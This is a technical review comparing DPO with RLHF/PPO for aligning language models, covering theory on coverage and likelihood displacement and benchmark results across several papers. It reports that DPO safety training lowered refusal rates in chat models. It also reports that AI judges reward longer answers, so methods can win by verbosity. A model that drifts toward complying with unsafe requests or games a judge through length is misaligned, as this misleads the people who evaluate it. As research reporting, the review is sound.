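The loss reaches zero when $b$ does, whether $a$ is 1 or 0.1. It doesn't depend on where the rest of the probability goes, so when $a$ is 0.1, a policy can produce $y_3$ the other 90% of the time and still have zero loss. RLHF cannot produce that policy, because its optimal policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by a finite factor that depends on the reward, and $y_3$ has a reference probability of zero. Xu and colleagues use the example to complete a proof that every policy RLHF can reach also minimises the DPO loss, but that RLHF cannot reach some of the policies that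 minimise it.

The example works only because the reference model gives $y_3$ zero probability. Rafailov and colleagues excluded such cases by assuming that the reference model gives every answer some probability, as real language models do. If $y_3$ had even a tiny probability, a reward model could give it an enormous score, since no pair in the data rules this out, and PPO would then favour $y_3$ too. The example also shows only that DPO can reach a bad policy. To test whether it does in practice, Xu and colleagues trained small networks on a problem with eight prompts and eight answers. DPO raised the probability of one answer missing from the data from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some missing answers, but PPO's KL penalty kept their probabilities low.

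Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, study a more realistic case. If one answer in a pair is always preferred, the implied reward gap is infinite, so they assume the true reward is bounded. They also assume DPO's implicit reward is almost correct for the answers the reference model writes. Suppose it is too low by 0.01 for both $y_1$ and $y_2$, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Each answer then has only $e^{-0.1}$, or about 90.5%, of the probability it should have, and the missing 9.5% goes to $y_3$. If the reference model never writes $y_3$, the policy's KL divergence from the reference model is infinite, despite the tiny error on the other two answers.

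Their general result uses a measure of coverage, the largest ratio between the probability that a policy gives an answer and the probability that the reference model gives it:

$$C = \max_{x,y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Both methods fall short of the optimal policy by at most an amount proportional to $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error of the reward on the reference model's answers. $C$ has to hold for every possible policy in DPO's bound, but only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model in RLHF's, so RLHF's bound is never worse and can be much better.

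This happens because the two methods apply their constraints to different answers. If the policy starts to write $y_3$, PPO's KL penalty includes it, but DPO computes its log-ratios only on answers in the dataset, so nothing in its loss keeps the probability of $y_3$ low. Online sampling provides this benefit even if nobody labels the new answers.

RLHF's guarantee also requires the reward model's scores to be bounded, which developers can ensure by clipping or normalising them. For example, if scores lie between 0 and 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the optimal policy can multiply the odds of an answer by at most $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. An answer with a reference probability of one in a million could then rise to at most about 2%. DPO's implicit rewards have no such limit. This difference also explains why Song and colleagues' result is consistent with Swamy and colleagues' theorem. When only the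 reward model's scores are bounded, the two methods no longer search the same set of rewards.

These are worst-case guarantees, and their constants are of little use for real models. If DPO's $C$ must hold for every policy, it is at least as large as the number of possible answers, which is enormous even for short texts. Song and colleagues concede that RLHF's constant can also be very large, because a small KL divergence still allows very high ratios for individual answers.

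They therefore tested the idea with Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), which adds a KL penalty on newly sampled answers to the ordinary DPO loss and uses no reward model. On summaries of Reddit posts, HyPO raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 42.2% to 46.4% for a model with 1.4 billion parameters and from 44.4% to 50.5% for one with 2.8 billion. It also cut the KL divergence from 44.9 to 27.1 and from 69.0 to 49.0, respectively. Its win rate was still below published results for PPO on the same task, so the missing penalty probably explains only part of DPO's disadvantage.

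### Chosen answers that become less likely

DPO can also lower the probability of the chosen answers in its own training data, as can be seen with the two answers about the moon. The middle row below repeats the policy from the earlier example, and the last row shows a policy that gives both answers a much lower probability.

| Model | Log-probability, chosen | Log-probability, rejected | Log-ratios | Scaled margin | Loss |
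|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | -42 | -44 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Policy from the earlier example | -40 | -45 | 2 and -1 | 0.3 | 0.554 |
| Policy with both answers less likely | -43 | -48 | -1 and -4 | 0.3 | 0.554 |

The two policies have the same margin and the same loss, but the earlier policy produces the chosen answer about 7.4 times as often as the reference model, while the later one produces it 37% as often. The probability that the later policy takes away from the pair must go to other answers, and the loss doesn't determine which ones.

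Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this likelihood displacement. They call it benign if the probability moves to answers as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones. They produced both kinds with a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but variants such as "yes" replaced it. When they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and the probability of "Yes" rose sharply.

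Their explanation starts from how a language model assigns probabilities to tokens. The model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, called the hidden vector, and each token has its own vector. The higher the dot product of the two, the more likely the token. A DPO step moves the hidden vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector, which raises the probability of any token whose vector points in that direction.

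Suppose "No" has the vector $(-3, 1)$, "Never" has $(-4, 0)$, and "Yes" has $(3, 0)$, where the first number represents agreement. "Never" disagrees more strongly than "No", so the difference between them is $(1, 1)$, which points towards agreement. A step in this direction changes the score of "No" by -2, of "Never" by -4 and of "Yes" by +3. The gap between "No" and "Never" grows as DPO intends, but "Yes" gains the most. (In real training the token vectors also change, which this example ignores.)

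For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the hidden vectors at every token. The score is $H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$, where $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of these vectors over the chosen and the rejected answer. They ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by this score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs with low, medium and high scores. Chosen answers lost more probability in the groups with higher scores. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict this loss.

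The most worrying result came from safety training, where DPO made two chat models refuse unsafe requests less often. Razin and colleagues had Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B each write two answers to every unsafe prompt. They marked refusals as better than compliance, and used a reward model to pick the better answer when both refused or both complied. Both answers were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. The researchers then trained the models on these pairs with DPO, with refusal as the only goal. On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. Rates on test prompts fell by similar amounts.

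The models had written these answers themselves, so starting with on-policy data doesn't prevent displacement. Adding a supervised term on the chosen answer, as Meta did for Llama 3, did prevent the drop. Training only on the 5% of pairs whose answers were least similar, after adjusting for length, raised refusal rates further. Using up to 15% of the pairs also worked, but beyond that refusal rates fell again.

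A model can improve even as the preferred answers in its training data become less likely. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* that a preference pair doesn't show whether both answers are good, both are bad, or only one is good. If both are bad, the model should write both less often. In a simulation by Song and colleagues with 100 possible answers, the training pairs covered only 50, and the best answer was not among them. Both DPO and reinforcement learning made the preferred training answers less likely and the best answer more likely, because all the answers shared 16 underlying features, which let the models generalise from one answer to another. In another simulation, the answers shared no features, and DPO raised the average probability of the unseen answers without any evidence that they were good. A developer who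 sees the preferred answers lose probability therefore has to check what the model writes instead.

### Limits of the policy and the reward model

Shi and colleagues also work out what happens when one of the models can't represent its target, even with unlimited data and perfect training.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the optimal policy** | Both methods reach the optimum | DPO is at least as good as RLHF |
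| **Policy cannot** | RLHF is at least as good as DPO | Equal if both model classes have the same limits, otherwise either may be better |

A limited reward model hurts RLHF because the policy learns from the reward model's errors. DPO avoids this problem by fitting the policy directly to the preferences, which works if the policy is sufficiently capable. A limited policy hurts DPO because DPO finds the one that best predicts the judges' choices, whereas RLHF first learns the correct reward and then finds the limited policy that earns the most of it, after the KL penalty. Shi and colleagues give a case in which even online DPO with a specially designed sampling method performs worse than RLHF. But when both model classes have the same limits, online DPO can outperform both RLHF and ordinary DPO.

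The setup of OpenAI's InstructGPT appears to favour DPO, since it paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy. RLHF appears to suit a developer who has access to a strong reward model but trains only a few added weights in a small policy. Size is only a rough guide, though, because a small model may represent the reward well if judging answers is easy. Nobody can check this directly, since the true reward is hidden.

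When data is limited, DPO can be less accurate than a reward model even if both the policy and the reward model are capable enough. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which the reward could depend on $d$ features of an answer but actually depends on only $k$ of them. With $n$ preference pairs, DPO's error is at least on the order of $d/n$, while a suitable reward model's error is roughly $k \log d / n$. For 10,000 possible features, 10 relevant ones and 100,000 pairs, these expressions equal 0.1 and about 0.001. The reward model does better because it can exploit the fact that few features matter, which DPO obscures by expressing the reward through the policy. But the hundredfold advantage requires a training method designed to look for a small number of features, and ordinary reward model training has no such explicit constraint.

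### Why RL could win without new information

RLHF usually trains its reward model on the same preference pairs that DPO would use. The reward model cannot contain more information about people's preferences than those pairs do, and sampling new answers from the policy adds none. Swamy and colleagues ask why RLHF often works better than DPO anyway.

The experiments compared online and offline training on summaries of Reddit posts, using the Pythia family of small open models. Both versions used the DPO loss and the same settings to keep the comparison fair. In the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries per post, a reward model trained on the original pairs ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and the worst. Online training led by about 10 to 12 percentage points in win rate, even as the amount of preference data varied. A reward model could also improve a policy that DPO had already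 trained on the same pairs.

Several explanations for the advantage of online training did not fit the results. Both versions had the same regularisation, optimiser and number of training steps. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely helped, so the advantage didn't seem to come from the quantity of new examples. Online training also improved a DPO policy when all the original pairs came from the SFT model, so the reward model didn't need unusually varied data.

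The experiments did show that an ordinary reward model predicts preferences better than DPO's implicit reward, even on pairs similar to the training data. Swamy and colleagues suggest that judging an answer is simpler than writing one. Judging a path through a maze only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while finding the path requires choosing the right direction at every junction. Similarly, an ordinary reward model only has to score a finished answer, while DPO has to learn a probability for each token, and the right probability depends on how good all the possible continuations are.

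If simple functions take less data to learn, RLHF can learn a simple reward model from preference pairs and then use computation to find a policy that scores well under it. DPO searches among all policies, including those that correspond to no simple reward model. On this view, reinforcement learning makes better use of limited data, although it adds no information.

The researchers tested whether the advantage disappears when judging is no longer easier than writing. They first limited the summaries to two words, so that writing one required almost no planning. Online training then improved the DPO policy's win rate by only about 1 percentage point. Next they scored normal summaries by how many words they shared, in order, with a particular human-written summary. Judging perfectly by this measure requires having that summary, which could then be copied out as the answer. Online training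 did not improve the score, even though another round of ordinary DPO raised it slightly, so there was still room to improve.

These tests support the hypothesis, but they allow other explanations. Song and colleagues' theory of coverage also predicts a smaller gap for two-word summaries, because there are fewer possible short answers and the data can cover a larger share of them. The word-matching test avoids this problem because the summaries keep their normal length. But in that test the reward model may have failed to learn such a complicated score, and a poor reward model would not help under any theory.

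The hypothesis also makes assumptions that may not hold for every task. One is that judging is easier than writing. Swamy and colleagues found evidence for this in summarisation, where a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries almost as well as one of equal size, and a much larger one did no better. Another is that neural networks learn simple functions from less data. Researchers have often observed this but disagree about why it happens. The matching theorem also assumes that reinforcement learning finds the optimal policy for the reward model. All the experiments used summarisation and the DPO loss, so they provide evidence for reward models and fresh answers but little about PPO itself.

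The premise that RL adds no information also holds only when training receives no new feedback. When a test suite checks a new program, or people label answers from the latest policy, training receives information that was not in the original preference pairs. That information is enough to explain why reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards outperforms DPO trained on a fixed dataset.

### Accounting for uncertainty in DPO

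Two methods from 2026 try to correct DPO without adding a reward model. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) address over-optimisation, in which the training loss keeps improving while the answers stop improving or get worse. They argue that DPO and RLHF share the underlying flaw of treating an estimated reward as exact.

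Earlier corrections made DPO more cautious about answers with little data. They guarantee a policy nearly as good as any policy the data covers well, even if the data doesn't cover every policy. But the guarantees require a model whose probabilities match those of the data's source, or that at least covers similar answers. Developers often lack such a model. For example, some of UltraFeedback's answers come from GPT-4, whose probabilities are not public.

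The new method, Pessimistic Ensemble based Preference Optimization (PEPO), splits the preference data into separate parts and trains a small set of added weights on each with a modified DPO loss. It then gives each answer the lowest probability that any of the resulting policies assigns to it, and rescales these probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose one policy gives Xu and colleagues' three answers probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9, and another gives them 0.95, 0 and 0.05. If we ignore a correction that PEPO makes for each prompt, the lowest values are 0.1, 0 and 0.05, and rescaling gives the missing answer $y_3$ a probability of one third, compared with 0.9 under the first policy.

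This works only if the policies disagree about answers that the data doesn't cover. They all start from the same model, so they could share its mistakes. Generation is also slower. PEPO can sample an answer from one policy and accept it with a probability that depends on the others, which would take nearly seven attempts on average in this example. A faster version applies the rule token by token but only approximates the result. Barla and colleagues report better results than DPO on models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. Their guarantee assumes a finite list of prompts and answers that the model learns separately, whereas a language model generalises across prompts and answers.

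Viano and colleagues instead use information that most preference datasets discard. In the Bradley-Terry model, a reward gap of 5 gives the better answer a 99.3% chance of winning, and a gap of 6 gives it 99.8%. A few comparisons can hardly distinguish the two, so the amount of data needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the range of rewards. This affects reward models trained on comparisons as well as DPO. Ratings reveal the size of the gap directly. One of their methods adds a term to the DPO loss:

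$$-\log \sigma(m) + \frac{(m-g)^2}{2V},$$

where $m$ is the gap between the two implicit rewards, $g$ is the gap between the ratings, and $V$ is larger when the ratings are less reliable. The added term keeps DPO from driving two almost equally good answers far apart. UltraFeedback already contains such ratings, which Zephyr's developers used to choose the pairs and then dropped. Across three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this method had the second-highest average win rate of those tested. The highest belonged to a related method by the same researchers, which makes DPO's target margin depend on the rating gap. But both methods still train only on differences between answers, so they don't directly prevent the chosen answer from losing probability.

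### Predictions that experiments can check

Nobody can observe the true reward behind human judgements, but researchers can create a task in which a known scoring function replaces those judgements. They can then limit the policy or the reward model and check whether the better method changes as Shi and colleagues predict. Shi and colleagues report controlled experiments that support their analysis, but results from a constructed task don't show which limits matter most in a commercial model.

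Ordinary training runs can test other predictions. If coverage is the main problem, DPO should improve when its pairs include more answers sampled from the current policy, and a KL penalty on fresh answers should help without a reward model. If likelihood displacement is the problem, removing pairs of very similar answers should help even when all the answers remain offline.

Swamy and colleagues expect the advantage of online training to grow in long conversations and in tasks that require planning many actions. They also expect it to vanish with enough preference data, but they tested too little data to show this. Longer tasks also make coverage harder, so a growing advantage would not by itself prove that judging is easier than writing. To separate the explanations, researchers could keep the length and source of the answers fixed, vary how complicated the judge's criterion is, and compare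 only runs whose reward models rank answers equally well.

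## Head-to-head experiments between DPO and PPO

DPO did better than PPO in the DPO paper's own tests, but PPO did better in the main comparisons of 2024. The gap was small for general chat and large for competitive programming.

### The tests in the DPO paper

Rafailov and colleagues began with a task for which they knew the true reward. They fine-tuned GPT-2-large, which has fewer than a billion parameters, on film reviews and then trained it to continue a review in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier labeled the preference pairs and scored the trained models. They made 22 training runs across all methods, varying $\beta$ from 0.05 to 5 for DPO and the target KL divergence from 3 to 12 for PPO. DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of KL divergence.

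DPO even beat a version of PPO that received the classifier's own scores rather than a learned reward model's. This indicates that PPO had not reached the optimum of its own objective, because when the reward is the true one, the best policy for that objective earns as much reward as any policy can at the same KL divergence. The researchers had tried to give PPO a fair chance by normalising its rewards and tuning its settings beyond those of an off-the-shelf version.

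For summaries of Reddit posts, the researchers used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and human preferences between summaries from a similar model. GPT-4 compared each new summary with one written by a person. DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO 57%, although the researchers had barely tuned DPO's $\beta$. On news articles, which were absent from the preference training, DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries 36% of the time and PPO's 26%.

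The wording of GPT-4's prompt could change the winner. In a direct comparison of DPO and PPO summaries, GPT-4 chose DPO's 47% of the time when told to judge which better covered the important points, and 54% of the time when told to judge conciseness as well. Human raters chose DPO's 58% of the time. Rafailov and colleagues used the conciseness prompt for their main results because, with the simpler prompt, GPT-4 favored long, repetitive summaries more than people did.

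"Direct Preference Optimization" had no working PPO model in its dialogue test. It trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO on Anthropic's preference data, but the public PPO model it tried as a baseline did no better than the base Pythia-2.8B at any prompt or temperature tested. It used best-of-128 sampling as a rough substitute for PPO, and DPO matched or beat it. The paper's direct evidence against PPO therefore came from its two other tasks, both narrow, and from models with at most 6 billion parameters.

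### Better PPO settings and harder tasks

Xu and colleagues wanted to know why DPO led academic benchmarks when products such as ChatGPT relied on PPO. They suspected that researchers were running PPO with poor settings, and tested three changes. They normalised the advantages, which puts them on a common scale within each batch, and used larger batches. They also updated the reference model slowly, as a moving average of the policy, so that the KL penalty no longer tied the policy to the original SFT model.

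They tested these changes with Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's dialogue data, and with Code Llama 34B on two sets of programming problems, APPS and CodeContest. Each row of the table adds one change to the row above. A reward model not used in training scored the dialogue. The APPS columns give the share of problems solved within five attempts, and the CodeContest column gives the share solved within a thousand.

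| Training | Dialogue score | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition | CodeContest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.532 | 38.6% | 3.9% | 12.0% |
| PPO with batches of 64 | 0.706 | 18.0% | 1.1% | 7.7% |
| With normalised advantages | 0.716 | 38.1% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| With larger batches | 0.716 | 42.3% | 7.5% | 19.6% |
| With a moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% | 9.1% | 21.4% |

The settings made little difference in dialogue, where even plain PPO scored well above DPO's 0.611. When GPT-4 compared the final dialogue models, PPO's answer won 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, with 28% ties. In programming, the settings determined whether PPO improved on the SFT model. Plain PPO solved fewer than half as many introductory problems as the SFT model, so a team that tested only that version would have concluded that PPO damages programming ability. With all three changes, PPO beat the SFT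 model at every level of difficulty.

A safety test by Xu and colleagues showed how much DPO depends on its data. They started from a Llama 2 7B model fine-tuned on the Alpaca examples and used preference pairs from a public safety dataset. PPO produced safe answers 99.5% of the time and DPO only 55.4%. Fine-tuning the starting model on the dataset's safe answers before DPO raised DPO's rate to 71.8%. Removing pairs in which both answers were unsafe then raised it to 80.8%, and removing those in which both were safe raised it to 95.8%. These changes closed most of the safety gap, but the last one made the answers much less helpful, and PPO stayed well ahead on helpfulness.

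For programming, PPO received a reward of 10 for a program that passed all the tests and 0 otherwise. APPS has no preference pairs, so Xu and colleagues sampled five programs per problem, labeled them using the tests, and ran DPO in rounds. The table shows the share of introductory problems solved within five attempts.

| Code Llama size | SFT | DPO in rounds | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 30.0% | 20.9% | 29.4% |
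| 13B | 33.7% | 33.0% | 36.4% |
| 34B | 38.6% | 34.2% | 44.4% |

PPO beat DPO at all three model sizes but improved on supervised fine-tuning only at the larger two. On CodeContest, each model generated 1,000 programs per problem, and Xu and colleagues submitted ten that passed the public tests. PPO solved 22.4% of the test problems, compared with 15.2% for the supervised fine-tuned model and 16.4% for AlphaCode, an earlier 41-billion-parameter system. Iterative DPO solved 3.2%. Ordinary DPO, trained on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, solved none and produced meaningless fragments of code.

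The score of zero is weak evidence about DPO in general, because the model solved 15.2% of the problems before training and none afterwards, which probably means the run failed. In addition, PPO learned from real test results, so the experiment did not compare two ways of using the same preference pairs. But DPO in rounds used test results too, and it still did worse than the SFT model on both programming benchmarks. One possible reason is that the model often failed to write any correct program in five attempts on APPS. When this happened, Xu and colleagues used a solution from the dataset as the chosen answer, so the pair contained code that the model had not written.

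### Separating the data from the algorithm

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang et al., 2024), from the Ai2 researchers behind Tülu 2, is a broader comparison that varied the preference data, algorithm, reward model and training prompts separately. In the main experiments, every run started from the SFT version of Tülu 2 13B, and the researchers evaluated the resulting models on 11 benchmarks of factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following.

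"Unpacking DPO and PPO" tested the effect of the data by using DPO to train the same starting model on each of 14 datasets. The starting model's average score was 56.8, and the trained models' averages ranged from 51.5 with votes from Chatbot Arena's 2024 dataset to 61.0 with UltraFeedback. The Chatbot Arena data cut the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1. UltraFeedback raised instruction following from 44.2 to 52.8 and truthfulness from 56.6 to 69.3, a larger gain in truthfulness than the "up to 8%" the paper's abstract gives as the benefit of good data. Small choices in preparing the data also mattered, as ranking UltraFeedback's answers by the average of GPT-4's separate grades gave a result 0.7 points higher than using its single overall score.

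To measure the effect of the algorithm, the researchers trained models with DPO and PPO on the same preference pairs from five datasets, each limited to 60,908 pairs. For PPO, they trained the reward model on these pairs, and the policy generated new answers to prompts from the same dataset. The table gives the average scores.

| Preference data | DPO | PPO | PPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange votes | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.6 |
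| Chatbot Arena votes, 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 | 1.2 |
| Anthropic's dialogues | 57.8 | 57.9 | 0.1 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 1.2 |

PPO led on all five datasets, by a statistically significant average of 0.7 points. The paper's headline figures, 1.2% across general tasks and 2.5% in mathematics, are the largest differences. DPO's average varied by 6.3 points depending on which of the five datasets was used, about five times PPO's largest lead across general tasks. This comparison is fairer than 1.2% against 8%, because the 8% measures improvement over a model with no preference training.

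PPO's advantage also varied by skill and dataset. On average it led DPO by 2.9 points in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, and trailed by 2.5 in truthfulness. Nearly all of the safety lead came from the Chatbot Arena data, where PPO scored 79.4 and DPO 67.3. On the other four datasets, their safety scores differed by less than a point. Ivison and colleagues noticed that PPO models were much more likely to write out their reasoning when solving problems, which may explain part of the lead in reasoning.

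The next experiments used different reward models but kept PPO and the UltraFeedback prompts. Replacing the 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised the score in grade-school mathematics from 53 to 58, but the overall average only from 62.2 to 62.8. Training the smaller reward model on a larger mixture of datasets lowered the policy's average to 61.6, even though the reward model did much better on a benchmark.

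The last experiment changed the prompts for which the policy wrote answers. PPO needs no labeled answers for these prompts, so a developer can choose ones that resemble the intended task. With prompts from the grade-school mathematics training set and a 70-billion-parameter reward model, the mathematics score reached 62, compared with 46 for the starting model. Adding mathematics and coding prompts to a general training run did not produce a better general assistant, and the average score fell from 62.8 to 62.4.

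### Newer base models and open-ended tasks

Later results don't show a consistent winner. Ivison and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with Llama 3 8B. DPO averaged 64.1, compared with 64.9 for PPO with a reward model of the same size and 65.8 for PPO with a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The paper states in one sentence that DPO did better, but its scores are higher for PPO. In Ai2's first tests for Tülu 3 later that year, length-normalised DPO beat PPO after more attempts at tuning DPO.

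Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also found little difference between DPO and reinforcement learning. In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, they trained the instruction-following versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on open-ended requests. For DPO, the model wrote five answers to each of 10,000 prompts, and GPT-4o-mini picked the best and the worst. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO with an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model. They also tested their own method, which used GRPO but rewarded answers for using key words from reference answers and for passing simple checks of length and format. The table gives averages over five benchmarks of open-ended tasks.

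| Training | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 29.3 | 41.0 |
| DPO | 33.1 | 44.0 |
| GRPO with a reward model | 33.7 | 44.5 |
| GRPO with rewards from reference answers | 36.4 | 46.4 |

On average, GRPO with a reward model led DPO by only 0.6 and 0.5 points. Keeping GRPO but changing the source of the reward added another 2.7 and 1.9 points. Jiang and colleagues had a reason to favour their own method, but no obvious reason to favour DPO or the ordinary reward model over the other. The results also varied by task. For the smaller model, GRPO scored 22.3 on AlpacaEval to DPO's 18.0, but DPO led by 59.3 to 55.3 on IFEval, where a program checks whether the answer obeys precise instructions.

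For open-ended tasks, then, the gap was about half a point in 2026, close to the 0.7 points that Ivison and colleagues found in 2024. This doesn't establish that the gap has stayed the same, because the later study used GRPO instead of PPO, its two methods learned from different judges, and the benchmarks differed. Nothing in the later study suggests that the gap has grown, and Tülu 3 shows that more work on DPO can reverse it.

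### Variants of DPO under equal tuning

A comparison between PPO and ordinary DPO might understate what direct training on preferences can do if DPO's variants differ greatly in quality. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do by training with eight losses on the same data, trying at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates for each. They gave every method a separate supervised fine-tuning stage, even ORPO, which was designed to combine fine-tuning with preference training.

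Adding a separate fine-tuning stage alone raised ORPO's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval from 14.8% to 24.1%, using Llama 3.1 8B trained on UltraFeedback. DPO's win rate was 23.4%. Adding a $\beta$ to ORPO's loss and tuning it brought further gains. A comparison between DPO and the original form of ORPO would have shown a large difference that came mostly from the training procedure.

With the full tuning, the four best losses on ArenaHard, a set of difficult prompts with an AI judge, were SimPO (21.5%), ORPO (20.9%), IPO (19.1%) and DPO (19.0%). The uncertainty was about 2 points either way, so their order is unclear. The other four losses scored between 13.5% and 17.3%. The four best all train on the gap between the chosen and the rejected answer, whereas the others raise the chosen answer's score and lower the rejected answer's score independently. Of the 70 ways to divide eight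 methods into two groups of four, this one gave the largest difference in average score, which would happen by chance one time in 70.

Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that training with the weaker kind of loss is less efficient because it partly shifts the scores of all answers to a prompt together, which doesn't improve their ranking. Such a shift doesn't reduce a pairwise loss. But the weaker kind did worse only on tasks of intermediate difficulty. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to summarise Reddit posts, seven of the eight methods won between 90.2% and 92.6% of comparisons, and the eighth won 87.2%.

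They did not test PPO, but their results suggest that replacing DPO with another well-tuned pairwise loss would change most comparisons with PPO only slightly. They also tuned the methods equally, with at least 24 settings each, a standard that comparisons with PPO rarely meet.

### Unequal tuning and compute

Ivison and colleagues tuned both algorithms, but only in pilot runs on two of the datasets. For DPO they tried three learning rates and three values of $\beta$. For PPO they tried four strengths of the KL penalty, several batch sizes and up to three passes over the prompts. More than one pass never helped and sometimes made training collapse. They tested only standard DPO; the length-normalised version, which later did best for Tülu 3, might have narrowed or closed the gap.

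The comparison did not equalise computation. With a 13-billion-parameter model and UltraFeedback, DPO took 9 hours on TPU chips and PPO took three days, while training the reward model took about 10 hours. Generating answers in larger batches cut a 60-hour PPO run to 12 hours, but the average score fell from 61.7 to 61.1, only 0.1 points above DPO's score on the same data.

Ivison and colleagues report an average score of 61.7 for the 60-hour run, although they describe its setup as the same one that scored 62.2 in the main comparison. If the two figures come from separate runs, repeating an experiment can change the average by half a point, which is not much less than PPO's average lead of 0.7. The fact that PPO consistently scored higher across five datasets is therefore better evidence for it than the size of its lead on any one of them.

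Whether the comparison was fair depends on whether labels or computing time is scarcer. Ivison and colleagues kept the number of labels the same, which is the right test for a laboratory with plenty of processors and costly human judgements. A small team with free preference data and a few days of computing time needs to compare PPO with other uses of the same time, such as testing several datasets with DPO. The dataset mattered so much that this testing could easily gain more than 0.7 points.

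### Judges that favour long answers

AI judges tend to prefer longer answers, so a method can win by making a model more verbose. AlpacaEval 2 reports a raw win rate and a length-controlled one, which estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (Sun, 2026) gives both figures for Gemma 2 9B after training with DPO, SimPO and AlphaDPO, a variant that adjusts the target margin for each pair.

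| Method | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 70.4% | 66.9% | 1,900 |
| SimPO | 66.1% | 73.1% | 1,754 |
| AlphaDPO | 65.3% | 74.9% | 1,682 |

Controlling for answer length reverses the whole ranking. DPO has the highest raw win rate and the longest answers, but it ranks last once the score accounts for length. AlphaDPO, which has the shortest answers, moves from last to first. The effect varies by model. When Sun trained Llama 3 8B with the same methods, DPO fell only from first to second, and AlphaDPO stayed last.

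Length control doesn't remove a judge's other preferences. In most of the work by Ivison and colleagues, PPO's reward model was trained on GPT-4's judgements, and GPT-4 also judged AlpacaEval. As they trained their best model for longer, its AlpacaEval 2 score kept rising, but its IFEval score peaked after half a pass over the prompts and its mathematics score after one. Anyone choosing a model by AlpacaEval alone would have picked one that had already become worse at other tasks.

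The same problem affects the comparison between algorithms. PPO beat DPO by an average of 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, but by only 0.1 in the instruction-following category as a whole, which combines two versions of AlpacaEval with IFEval. PPO tended to do better on both versions of AlpacaEval, which an AI judge scores, so its average must have been lower than DPO's on IFEval, which a program scores.

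### What the results imply for frontier models

The largest model in these published comparisons has 34 billion parameters, and the largest one trained for general chat has 13 billion. Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion. The best evidence that size matters comes from Xu and colleagues' tests on introductory programming problems, where PPO scored 0.6 points lower than supervised fine-tuning at 7 billion parameters, but 2.7 points higher at 13 billion and 5.8 points higher at 34 billion. A frontier laboratory could reasonably expect reinforcement learning from test results to help its models write code. But three sizes of one model family are too few to predict how large the benefit would be, and the experiment doesn't show that PPO would do better than GRPO or another form of reinforcement learning.

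For chat, the evidence is compatible with either choice. A laboratory with ample computing power might accept several times the computation for an improvement of about one point, while a smaller developer might not. Ivison and colleagues also trained each reward model only once, without the repeated rounds of new preferences that OpenAI and Meta used. Such rounds could make PPO more effective, but Meta also used them with DPO in Llama 3. Meta hasn't published the scores from its own comparison, so others can't check whether the results from small models hold at the scale of Llama 3.

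## Experiments on fresh and fixed training answers

Ivison and colleagues compared PPO, which trained the model on answers it had just generated, with DPO, which trained it on a fixed dataset. PPO did slightly better, which could have been due to its algorithm or to the fresh answers. Researchers can separate these causes by testing the same loss on each kind of answer, or different losses on equally fresh answers.

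### One loss, two sources of answers

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) used IPO, a variant of DPO with a squared-error loss, for both online and offline training. In offline training, the policy learned from a fixed set of preference pairs. In online training, it generated two new answers to each prompt, and a preference model picked the better one. A preference model resembles a reward model but takes both answers as input together.

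An 11-billion-parameter model replaced human judges. It labeled the pairs in four public datasets and later judged the trained policies. Offline training used these labels directly, while online training used a 770-million-parameter preference model that had learned from them and copied the judge imperfectly. The researchers also tried several settings offline but only one online. Even so, policies trained online generally won more often at the same KL divergence from the starting model, and their best win rate was higher on all four datasets.

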